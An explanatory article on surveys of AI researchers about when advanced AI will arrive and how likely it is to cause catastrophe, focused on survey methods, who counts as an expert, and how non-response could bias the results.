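# Surveys of AI researchers on the pace of AI progress and the risk of catastrophe

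## How surveys of AI researchers work

In surveys of AI researchers, people who study artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when machines will acquire particular abilities and how well or badly that will turn out for humanity. Academics, research groups and polling firms have run more than a dozen since 2012. The longest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran in four rounds, or waves, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its best-known results are a date by which machines could outdo people at every task and a probability that advanced AI leads to human extinction or something about as bad. Both are based on individual researchers' guesses, entered in a web form that took about 15 minutes to complete.

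### Why ask researchers

No model of AI progress is generally accepted in the field, and the models that people have built give very different dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the journal paper on the 2022 and 2023 survey waves, lists the median dates that such models give for AI that matches people in general or transforms the economy. A model that estimates the necessary computing power from biology gives 2052, and one that relies on software copies of human brains gives 2064. Two others give dates after 2100, and a model of how research insights accumulate gives a date after the year 3000. Part of the spread comes from differences in what the modellers were forecasting, but a range this wide is not much help for planning.

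The case for relying on AI researchers' judgement is that they know the technology and have watched how fast it moves. The case against is that they are not experts in forecasting, and many of the things that will set the pace of progress (money, politics, regulation) lie outside their field. Grace and her co-authors concede this.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, which she published in October 2025, Grace gives two further reasons for surveying researchers. The first is that people have often claimed that nobody working in AI worries that it will end in catastrophe, and a survey can show whether that is true. The second is that a government deciding whether to speed up or regulate a technology is already relying on somebody's guess about the future, so it may as well hear the guesses of a few thousand informed people. The first reason is easier to defend because it depends only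 on the survey measuring what researchers think, while the second depends on their views carrying some information about what will happen. Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable.

### Medians, means and distributions

Suppose a survey asks five researchers how many years it will take before there is an even chance that a machine has written a prize-winning novel, and they answer 5, 10, 15, 30 and 190. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, which is 15 years. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, which is 250 divided by 5, or 50 years. The answer of 190 pulls the mean above the other four answers, but the median would still be 15 if that answer were 31.

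The problem is worse if the fifth researcher writes "never", because the mean can't be calculated until someone replaces the word with a number. The 2023 ESPAI team used 100 million years, which would give these five people a mean of about 20 million years but leave the median at 15.

A single date also doesn't show how sure a person is. The researcher who answered 15 might add that there is a 10% chance of the novel within 5 years and a 90% chance within 60. These three answers are points on a curve of probability against time, which climbs towards 100%. The curve describes the researcher's probability distribution, or how their belief is spread over the possible dates. A colleague who put the 10% point at 12 years and the 90% point at 20 would have the same middle date but be far more confident in it.

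AI Impacts collects three such pairs for every milestone, draws a curve for each respondent, and averages the curves into one forecast. It therefore averages the probabilities for each year rather than the years themselves. A person who says "never" contributes a probability of almost zero to each year, so the 100 million does not distort the forecast. Grace and colleagues checked that its exact size made no difference.

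Questions about catastrophe are simpler because respondents answer with a percentage. But a minority with high answers can lift the mean well above the median, so it matters which one a headline uses.

### The main surveys since 2012

Most of the large surveys invite everyone who has recently published a paper at certain conferences. The ESPAI does this, as did Baobao Zhang and colleagues for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports forecasts from researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences on machine learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from data). Julian Michael and colleagues used the same method to survey researchers in computational linguistics. Other surveys chose participants differently. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI experts in 2012 and 2013, and the Generation Lab polled computer science professors in 2023. The largest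 survey in the table, by O'Donovan and colleagues, is about 50% larger than the 2023 ESPAI.

Two recent surveys are smaller. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, two groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked a panel of researchers, policy advisers and governance specialists from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read their peers' reasoning, and revise their answers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026.

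| Survey | Field date | Published | Population | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 2016 | AI experts | – |
| ESPAI 2016 | 2016 | 2017; journal 2018 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 352 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Late 2019 | Forecasts June 2022 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 524 |
| Michael and colleagues | 2022 | 2022 | Authors at computational linguistics conferences | 327 |
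| ESPAI 2022 | June–August 2022 | 2022; journal 2025 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 |
| Generation Lab | 2023 | 2023 | Computer science professors | 216 |
| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | January 2024; journal October 2025 | Authors at six AI venues | 2,778 |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | – | 2025 | AI researchers | Over 4,000 |
| ESPAI 2024 | December 2024 | 2026 | Authors at six AI venues | 1,580 |
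| MIT panel | Late 2025 | June 2026 | Researchers, policy advisers, technologists, governance specialists | 272 |
| Cybernews | 1–9 October 2026 | October 2026 | Authors of work on AI and machine learning | 103 |

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a project that surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists and technologists every month. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is instead a repeated cross-section, in which AI Impacts invites a new set of paper authors for each wave, only some of whom have answered before. If the ESPAI forecast changes between waves, either researchers have changed their minds or different researchers have answered, and the overall results alone cannot show which.

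### Inside an ESPAI questionnaire

The 2023 wave is the best documented. The team began with the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of six venues, and found e-mail addresses for 20,066 of them. Each person got an advance notice and then an invitation with a private link. The invitation gave the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that strong views on risk would have less effect on who took part. However, the e-mails included some of the organisers' names and affiliations and links to earlier waves, so a curious recipient could have worked out that the survey would ask about risk.

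Respondents received $50 or a charity donation of the same value. The team had first tested the payment by offering it to a random 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. The team then sent at least four reminders before the survey closed on 24 October.

When a researcher opened the link, the software randomly assigned them one of two question formats for the whole session. Half the respondents got fixed-probabilities questions, which asked in how many years the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half got fixed-years questions, which asked how likely the milestone was within 10, 20 and 50 years. For one milestone, the last interval is 40 years instead of 50 because of a mistake in an early wave, which the team has kept so that the waves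 stay comparable.

The survey also chose each person's topics at random. AI Impacts shows most questions to between 5% and 50% of respondents. This keeps the median completion time to about 16 minutes while covering far more topics than one person would tolerate, and it lets the team test several wordings of the same question on comparable groups. A question in a survey of 2,778 people may have only 655 answers because the other respondents were never shown it. Since those 655 were chosen at random, they fairly represent the rest, though with more statistical noise than the full group would have. The noise becomes a real problem in a small wave, such as the 2022 survey, where the two questions on human extinction received 149 and 162 answers.

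The dates come from three blocks of questions. One concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to ignore tasks that inherently require a human, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what firms will adopt. They are also asked to assume that science continues without major disruption. The 2023 survey received 1,714 usable answers on HLMI.

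The block of questions on full automation of labor (FAOL) covers occupations, while the HLMI block covers tasks. FAOL arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents first estimate when machines could take over the work of a truck driver, a surgeon, a retail salesperson and an AI researcher. They then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated and estimate when that will happen. Finally, they forecast FAOL, which 774 respondents did in 2023.

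The milestone block covers 39 concrete tasks, including folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee, assembling any LEGO set from its instructions, winning an undergraduate mathematics contest, and building a website that takes payments. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Each respondent gets four tasks, which yields about 250 estimates per task.

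The survey also asked about the consequences of AI. All respondents were asked to assume that HLMI exists and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Near the end, each respondent also got one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". About half estimated the probability that future AI advances cause this outcome. A quarter estimated the probability that it happens because people cannot control advanced AI, and the remaining quarter estimated the probability that AI advances cause it within a hundred years. Random subsets of respondents also rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserve, including deepfakes and worsening inequality, and said how much society should prioritise research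 on AI safety.

AI Impacts tests questions by having people take the survey while explaining aloud what they think each question means and how they are reaching an answer. This is a good way to catch questions that readers misunderstand, but it doesn't prevent every error. In 2023, about 200 respondents gave at least one forecast in which the probability of having reached a milestone fell over time, which is impossible because a milestone once reached stays reached. The team discarded 555 such answers, around 3% of the milestone answers. Other respondents entered a calendar year, such as 2033, instead of a number of years, and the team converted those answers.

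### What changed between waves

The wording of the questions has hardly changed between surveys. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the 2023 survey as a rerun of the 2016 and 2022 questionnaires. The additions were mainly seven more tasks, the hundred-year version of the extinction question, and a set of questions on what AI systems will be like in 2043.

The pool of people invited changed much more than the questions did. In 2016 and 2022, invitations went to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and in 2022 only to a random half of them, because AI Impacts was sharing its list of addresses with another survey. In 2023 the team wrote to every author it could reach from those two conferences and from ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. AAAI and IJCAI cover a wider range of AI than the machine-learning conferences do.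 To check whether the added researchers affected the comparison with 2022, Grace and colleagues looked separately at the 58% of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Their opinions were very close to those of the full sample, so the wider invitation list was probably not the main cause of the change in forecasts between 2022 and 2023.

The 2024 wave used the same six venues. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 and received 2,052 responses. Some respondents had been invited by mistake, and removing them left the 1,580 in the table. The drop from 2,778 to 1,580 therefore overstates the fall in participation, though 2,052 is still fewer than in the previous wave.

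The 2024 answers also took much longer to appear. The 2023 survey closed in late October, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) published a first version of their paper in early January. Researchers filled in the next questionnaire in December 2024, but the results came out in the late summer of 2026 (Portfolio gives September), when the answers were almost two years old. Forecasts in this field can change a lot in less time than that. In the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 waves, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and the forecast date for an even chance of HLMI moved thirteen years earlier.

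## Who counts as an AI expert

The ESPAI defines an AI expert as someone who has recently published a paper at one of six venues. Other surveys have selected experts by citation counts, attendance at a conference, or a job in AI governance. The choice of criterion can move the forecast dates by a decade or more.

### Three kinds of expertise

In these surveys, "expert" can mean someone who is good at building AI, someone who knows where the field is going, or someone who is good at forecasting. Building AI takes technical skill, often in one small area. Knowing where the field is going requires broader knowledge, including which methods are improving and how much companies are spending on computing power. Good forecasters give probabilities that match how often things happen, so about 70% of the things they call 70% likely do happen. Skill at building AI may not help someone predict its progress,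 just as an engineer who designs jet turbines may have no better idea than anyone else of how many people will fly in 2050.

A list of conference authors selects for the ability to do research that reviewers accept, not for forecasting skill. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, only 7.6% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive, and 10.3% said the same about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Grace and her co-authors take these low figures as a sign that the survey did not mainly attract people with an ideological interest in the subject. That is reasonable, but the figures also mean that few of the forecasts come from people who have seriously studied the question.

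The MIT Delphi panel recruited people for their knowledge of where AI is going, particularly the harm it might do. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people could qualify with two years in a relevant job, such as one at an AI laboratory, a government agency or a policy think tank, or with at least three substantive research contributions. Participants could nominate colleagues, and anyone could nominate themselves. These rules let in people who know a lot about AI policy but have never trained a model. They probably also favour people who already worry about AI.

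Surveyors who want to select for forecasting skill need a record of past forecasts. METR (2025), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute that questioned 8 specialists in AI forecasting and, separately, 10 superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Such groups can disagree even on narrow questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median expert saw an even chance that by 2030 an AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median superforecaster gave 2028, and the median member of the public 2037.

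A good record on short-term questions may not carry over to questions about AI that outperforms people at everything. The RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), largely drafted by language models and then checked by people, points out that AI experts have no track record on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. It also argues that superforecasters' skill may not transfer, because in one tournament superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed about AI risk after months of discussion. That argument is weak, since a lasting disagreement shows only that at least one side is wrong.

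### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, gave the same short questionnaire to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. The first group was the 88 participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller had organised. Most of them did no technical work, and many doubted claims that progress in AI would be easy. The second was the 111 people at two linked meetings on AGI in Oxford, one of which was about AGI's impacts and risks. Müller and Bostrom describe this group as committed to the view that AI research should return to the goal of general intelligence. They also wrote to about 250 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers, and to the 100 most-cited living authors in AI according to a Microsoft database.

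Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine intelligence able to do most human jobs "at least as well as a typical human". This is much less demanding than the ESPAI's definition, which covers every task, so the two surveys' HLMI dates are not directly comparable. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have specified what "most" meant.

Respondents chose the years by which they thought HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely to exist, and could tick "never" for any of the three. They then assumed that HLMI exists and estimated the probability that machines greatly surpassing every human in most professions (superintelligence, in the paper's terms) would follow within two years and within thirty. Finally, they divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad ("existential catastrophe"). The last column of the table shows means, and the other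 estimates are medians.

| Group | Invited | Answered | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance | 90% chance | Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | Extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 88 | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% | 18% |
| AGI meetings | 111 | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% | 6% |
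| 100 most-cited authors | 100 | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 75% | 18% |

The overall median date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2040, the same as the AGI group's median. The other three groups' medians were eight to ten years later. The AGI group strongly influenced the overall result because it supplied 72 of the 170 responses. Its response rate was 65%, compared with 29% for the most-cited authors and 10% for the Greek researchers. Some people belonged to more than one group, and Müller and Bostrom counted their answers once for each group.

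The group mix matters even more for the result on bad outcomes. Müller and Bostrom summarize the chance that HLMI turns out bad or extremely bad as about one in three, based on the overall mean of 31%. The two categories add up to 36% for the AGI group and 35% for the philosophers, but only 21% for the most-cited authors and 19% for the Greek researchers. The better figure for what leading technical researchers thought is therefore about one in five. Müller and Bostrom describe this as a split between theoretical and technical groups, but that label doesn't fit well, because they also write that the vast majority of the AGI participants do technical work. Interest in general intelligence and its risks seems a likelier explanation.

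All four groups thought superintelligence was unlikely to arrive within two years of HLMI. The overall median probability was 10%, and no group's median was above 15%. The groups differed much more on whether it would arrive within thirty years, with a median of 90% in the AGI group and 50% among the most-cited authors.

The dates also leave out some sceptics. Only 7 respondents ticked "never" for a 50% chance of HLMI, but 28 (16.5%) ticked it for a 90% chance, and Müller and Bostrom excluded these answers from the averages. Counting them as later than any date would probably make the 2075 figure later. Other sceptics refused to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who had spoken at the 2011 conference, told Müller and Bostrom that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents from the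 philosophy and most-cited groups to answer, and three did. The two from the most-cited group expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, but Müller and Bostrom acknowledge that little can be concluded from three people.

Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey rated their own expertise on these questions at 5.85 on average, on a scale from 0 to 9. Müller and Bostrom say they aimed to gauge perceptions, not to produce well-founded predictions. The earlier polls they review also varied widely. In 2006, at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 41% of 123 people said that machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would never happen. Three years later, 21 attendees of an AGI conference gave an even chance that a machine would do Nobel-level research by 2045. The two polls asked different questions,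 but the wording is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### Walsh's comparison with non-experts

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, suspected that the AGI participants had made Müller and Bostrom's dates earlier. In January and February 2017, he repeated their HLMI question and definition in a survey reported in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017). His AI experts were authors from two large general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. His robotics experts were authors from a leading robotics conference and Fellows of a professional robotics society. For comparison, he surveyed readers of *The Conversation*, a news site where academics write, who had followed a link in an article about a poker-playing program.

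| Group | Respondents | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 200 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 101 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Non-experts | 548 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

Both groups of experts expected a 50% chance of HLMI more than two decades later than the readers did. They also picked fewer occupations when Walsh asked which of 70 were at risk of automation within two decades. The AI experts picked 31.1 on average and the robotics experts 29.0, compared with 36.5 for the readers. Walsh notes that Müller and Bostrom's respondents, whose median forecast was 2040, were closest to his non-experts.

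This supports Walsh's suspicion, but the AGI participants can't account for the whole difference. Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors gave 2050 for an even chance, 11 years earlier than Walsh's AI experts. The way Walsh asked may explain some of the remaining gap. His respondents chose from a short list of dates, and they had first judged 70 occupations, which may have reminded them how varied human work is. The last date on the list was 2100, followed by "after 2100" and "never", so the figures of 2109 and 2118 depend on an assumption about how long a period "after 2100" covers.

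The readers were not representative of the public either. About 85% had a degree, and they had just read about a machine beating top poker players and forecasts of job losses. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 results, by contrast, the public expected slower progress than the experts did. The two surveys covered different questions, but together they give little support to the idea that outsiders always expect AI sooner than experts do.

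Walsh also describes a poll by Oren Etzioni, who had the same doubts about Müller and Bostrom's sample. In March 2016 Etzioni asked 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would arrive, and 80 answered. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years, and 25% never. The poll does not clearly rebut Müller and Bostrom, because "more than 25 years" covers forecasts as different as 2045 and 2500. Walsh thinks the answers are too coarse to support many conclusions.

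### Recent conference authors

AI Impacts and Zhang and colleagues invite everyone who has recently published at certain conferences. This leaves organisers much less room to hand-pick respondents, because once they have chosen the conferences, their contacts and opinions about who is eminent don't affect who is invited. Anyone can check the invitation list against the published proceedings. The list is also long enough to yield thousands of answers, whereas Müller and Bostrom got 29 from their group of most-cited authors.

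The drawback is that a doctoral student with one paper counts as much as a professor who has run a laboratory for thirty years, and doctoral students write many conference papers. This may matter less than it seems, because Grace and colleagues found no significant relation between time in the field and forecasts of high-level machine intelligence. But their comparison covered only about 200 people, so it could easily have missed a modest relation.

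Narrow specialists are a harder problem. An author may have spent years on planning algorithms or optimisation proofs and know little more about the newest language models than an interested outsider. Adding AAAI and IJCAI in 2023 brought in more of these specialists but hardly changed the results. A wide range of specialists may even be an advantage when the question is whether machines will do every task, since a robotics researcher knows about obstacles that a language-model researcher never meets.

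The list probably also under-represents researchers at frontier companies, which build the most capable AI systems and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies have commercial reasons to keep results secret, and a researcher who publishes nothing at the six venues in a given year isn't invited. Somebody who leaves a university for one of these companies could therefore drop off the list just as they start working with the newest systems. Those who do publish may also be less likely to respond. Grace and colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents in 2023, and the share who worked in industry was 61% as large among respondents as among non-respondents. Industry includes far more than the frontier companies, so this figure doesn't show how many of their staff took part.

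### Frontier companies and universities

The missing staff matter more if their views differ from those of other researchers, and *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) gives some reason to think they do. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and five worked at other firms or nonprofits. The interviews covered AI that does AI research and whether it could set off an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI designs a better one, faster than the last.

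Most of the current frontier staff saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvements. The academics were more divided and more sceptical of explosive growth, and several named major obstacles. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could come up with ideas that change a field. But the disagreement was more about how soon and how fast AI research could be automated than about whether it could be. Only two of the 25 clearly rejected the premise that AI could improve itself in this way, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

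Interviewees gave competing explanations for the divide. A former frontier researcher said that people inside the companies had seen one argument against rapid progress after another turn out to be false. A doctoral student said that academics who raise the subject risk looking like crackpots. If they are right, frontier staff have better information and more freedom to discuss it, and a survey that mostly misses them will give dates that are too late. But company staff also said that firm believers in rapid progress tend to leave universities for the companies, and sceptics said that firms that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate. If so, surveying more frontier staff would mostly add more believers. The four former employees had mixed views on how clear the path was, which might suggest that inside knowledge alone doesn't settle the question, though four people who chose to leave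 are very weak evidence.

Twenty-five interviews also can't show how common either view is. With only seven frontier staff and nine academics, two or three different interviewees could have changed the results. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom about one in seven took part, and did not choose participants at random. They found seven through searches for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight through relevant workshops, and ten through referrals and professional contacts. Field alone devised the categories for the answers, and no one else checked them. For the charts, Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, sorted participants by position, although Anthropic is one of the companies that the study covers. The totals don't always match. The abstract says 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments increasingly to keep AI with advanced research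 abilities for internal use, while the results section says half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question did.

Even if the divide is real and large, inviting more frontier staff would barely change the ESPAI's headline dates. Suppose they made up 5% of respondents and on average gave HLMI a 60% chance of arriving by 2035, while everyone else gave it 30%. AI Impacts averages the probabilities with equal weight, so the combined figure would be 31.5%. Doubling the share of frontier staff would raise it only to 33%. Readers who think frontier staff know better would need to see their answers separately and then judge how much of the difference comes from inside knowledge.

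## Who answers, and how far non-response could bias the results

Most of the researchers AI Impacts contacts do not respond. Grace and colleagues report that 2,778 researchers responded in 2023, a response rate of 15%, down from 17% in 2022. AI Impacts describes the 2016 rate as somewhat higher than the 2023 rate, and Portfolio gives 10% for 2024.

The latest drop in the response rate looks a little steeper than it was, because the 2023 rate leaves out 1,607 addresses that bounced, while the 2024 rate seems to include every address. If every address is counted, the 2023 rate was just under 14%. The 2024 responses include 472 from people invited by mistake, but if they responded about as often as everyone else, the rate among the people the survey meant to invite was still about 10%.

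| Survey | Invited or eligible | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 549 | 170 | 31% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 2,652 | 524 | 20% |
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | 6,323 | 327 | 5% |
| ESPAI 2022 | – | 738 | 17% |
| ESPAI 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| ESPAI 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% |

These response rates are ordinary for surveys of this size. Grace and colleagues cite Hamilton (2003), who found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys but expected only about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. O'Donovan and colleagues got 4%. Surveys with ordinary response rates can still be biased.

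### From response rate to bias

Not taking a survey at all is called unit non-response, and taking it but skipping a question is item non-response. Either one biases a result only if the missing people would have answered differently. For a mean, the size of the bias follows from simple arithmetic. If *r* is the share of people who respond, the true mean for everyone invited is

true mean = *r* × (respondents' mean) + (1 − *r*) × (non-respondents' mean)

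and subtracting this from the respondents' mean gives

bias = (1 − *r*) × (respondents' mean − non-respondents' mean).

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that in 2023, the 1,321 people who answered the general question about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment gave a mean answer of 16.2%. Nobody knows what the other 85% of researchers would have said. If their mean answer were 5%, the true mean would be 0.15 × 16.2% + 0.85 × 5%, or about 6.7%, and the survey's figure would be 9.5 percentage points too high. If their mean were 14%, the survey's figure would be less than 2 points too high. If it were 16.2%, there would be no bias, even at a response rate of 1%.

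The fall in the response rate between 2023 and 2024 therefore has little effect on the possible bias. It raises the multiplier from 0.85 to 0.90, which in the first example increases the bias from 9.5 points to 10.1. A change in who responds could increase the bias far more.

The formula doesn't work for medians, which require a count of the people on each side of a line. On the 2023 question about the long-run effects of HLMI, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, so 42% gave less. The median for everyone invited falls below 5% once more than half of them would answer below 5%. If *x* is the share of non-respondents who would do so, the tipping point is where

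0.15 × 42% + 0.85 × *x* = 50%,

which gives an *x* of about 51%. So the median drops below 5% if 52% of non-respondents would have answered below 5%, compared with 42% of respondents. This is not a large gap. Even if no respondent at all had answered below 5%, the tipping point would only have been 59%, because with 85% of people missing, the missing people nearly settle the median by themselves.

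The 2024 median is even more sensitive to non-response. Portfolio reports that 51% of respondents that year put the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more, pooling the three versions of the question. The other 49% answered below 10%. With a response rate of 10%, the median for everyone invited would fall below 10% if just over 50% of non-respondents would have answered below 10%. That share is little more than one percentage point higher than among respondents, so it would be unwise to make much of the median having reached 10%.

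In 2023, 38% of the 2,704 recently published AI researchers who answered the HLMI question, or about a thousand people, gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. That number would be the same even if every non-respondent had put the chance at zero. It is enough to refute the claim that nobody in the field worries about such an outcome, but it doesn't show how common the worry is.

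### Why worried researchers might answer more often

In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader called lilly raised the usual objection that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about the risks and so may not have opened the survey. Lilly thought they would probably have answered differently from those who did. The invitation did not mention risk, so lack of concern could only have reduced responses if recipients guessed the subject or if the future of AI appeals more to people who worry about it. Both are possible, especially as earlier waves of the survey had attracted a lot of press coverage.

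Grace thinks people who work on AI safety are probably over-represented. They often know about the survey and are keen to take it, and a handful wrote to check that their colleagues had been invited. There is also some evidence that some people decline because they dislike this kind of research. In 2024 the team gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had declined, and 12 did. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such surveys, such as support for slowing AI progress or a shift of attention from present risks to long-term ones.

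Grace says this tiny poll suggests that such motives could account for about 10% of non-respondents, though she doubts the figure is that high. If it were, and if all of these people would have put the risk at zero while the other non-respondents matched the respondents, the true mean in 2023 would have been about 14.8%, only slightly below the respondents' 16.2%.

People who opened the survey and left are another possible source of bias. In 2023, 492 people, or 15% of those who opened it, left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages before the software required an answer, and only the third mentioned human extinction. AI Impacts concludes that any bias from this source is small. That is fair for the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome, which would fall only to about 13.8% if all 492 were counted as zeros. The median could be affected more. If all 492 would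 have given a probability below 5%, including them would raise the share of answers below 5% from 42% to about 51%, and the median would fall below 5%. It is very unlikely that all of them left because they thought the risk was low (some were presumably just busy), but the calculation shows that the median is sensitive to their missing answers.

### An audience that chose the subject

Kestin and Soares's audience survey shows how people can answer when they attend a talk because of its subject. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on artificial superintelligence that he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, moderated. Before the talk, members of the audience answered a question that Kestin and Soares had adapted from the ESPAI's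 general extinction question.

About 180 people attended, and 129 of them (roughly 72%) took the first survey. Among the 89 who also completed a second survey after the event, the mean answer in the first survey was 50.5%, more than three times the ESPAI figure, and 57% put the risk at 40% or higher. Their mean rose to 56.9% in the second survey. A survey answered by 15% of authors selected by publication can easily be more representative than one answered by 72% of people who chose to hear a talk about human extinction.

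Self-selection doesn't explain all of the gap between 16.2% and 50.5%, and Kestin and Soares don't claim that it does. They list several other differences:

- Most of the audience were not AI researchers. About half worked outside academia, 15% were retired, and only 10 of the 89 called their knowledge of the arguments about AI risk expert-level.
- The question told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which may have pushed answers up.
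- People chose from seven ranges instead of typing a number. Kestin and Soares then treated each answer as the midpoint of its range.
- More than two years had passed since the 2023 ESPAI, and AI had improved a lot.

The answer ranges may have affected the result more than is obvious. The middle of the seven options was 40–60%, which the form described as roughly a coin flip, and people who have no idea often choose the middle option. The lowest option was "under 5%", which was counted as 2.5% even for somebody who would have typed 0.1%. So 50.5% is a poor guide to the effect of self-selection alone, but it works as a deliberately high guess at how worried an enthusiast might be.

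### AI Impacts' case against a large bias

Most of the evidence against serious non-response bias comes from AI Impacts, which is defending its own work. Grace, who wrote the FAQ to answer critics, calls the quality of the survey's methodology "exceptionally high". The funders of the 2022 and 2023 waves, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also support work on AI risk. Grace replies that money for such surveys is easy to find, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on payments to reduce non-response bias and then create that bias to please a funder. The anonymised data are public, so outsiders can check her claims about respondents, though they can't check her claims about non-respondents in the same way.

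Grace first points to the invitation's vague wording, but that couldn't stop people from recognising the organisers. In 2022 she sent small batches of invitations with different logos, including those of the University of Oxford, MIRI and AI Impacts, and some with no logo. Before reminders, every combination of logos got a response rate of 8% or 9%. Grace thinks she would have noticed if MIRI's logo had attracted many worried researchers.

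This is weak evidence, because she was changing other parts of the e-mails at the same time and says it was not a careful experiment. A logo could also change who responds without changing the response rate, for example by attracting ten worried people and putting off ten sceptics. The 2016 wave is stronger evidence. AI Impacts was almost unknown then, so few people can have responded because they recognised it, yet the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was already 5%.

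Another possible source of bias is that unconcerned people start the survey but quit when they reach the questions about extinction. In 2023, 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. In Grace's worst case, the least concerned 5% dropped out and the least concerned 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is 5%, the same as the reported median. This largely rules out item non-response as a source of bias in the 2023 median. The argument is much weaker for 2022, when only 73% finished.

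A low dropout rate among people who see the questions doesn't show that few people declined because they expected those questions, though Grace argues that it does. Someone ten minutes into a survey that pays $50 has good reasons to finish it, whatever they think of the questions, while someone who hasn't opened the e-mail has invested no time and has little reason to start.

Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents from 2023 to learn about the people who never started the survey. Besides the shortage of industry researchers, they found that women were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the overall rate. According to the FAQ, people with an undergraduate degree from Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate, though the paper describes this group only as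 people in Asia.

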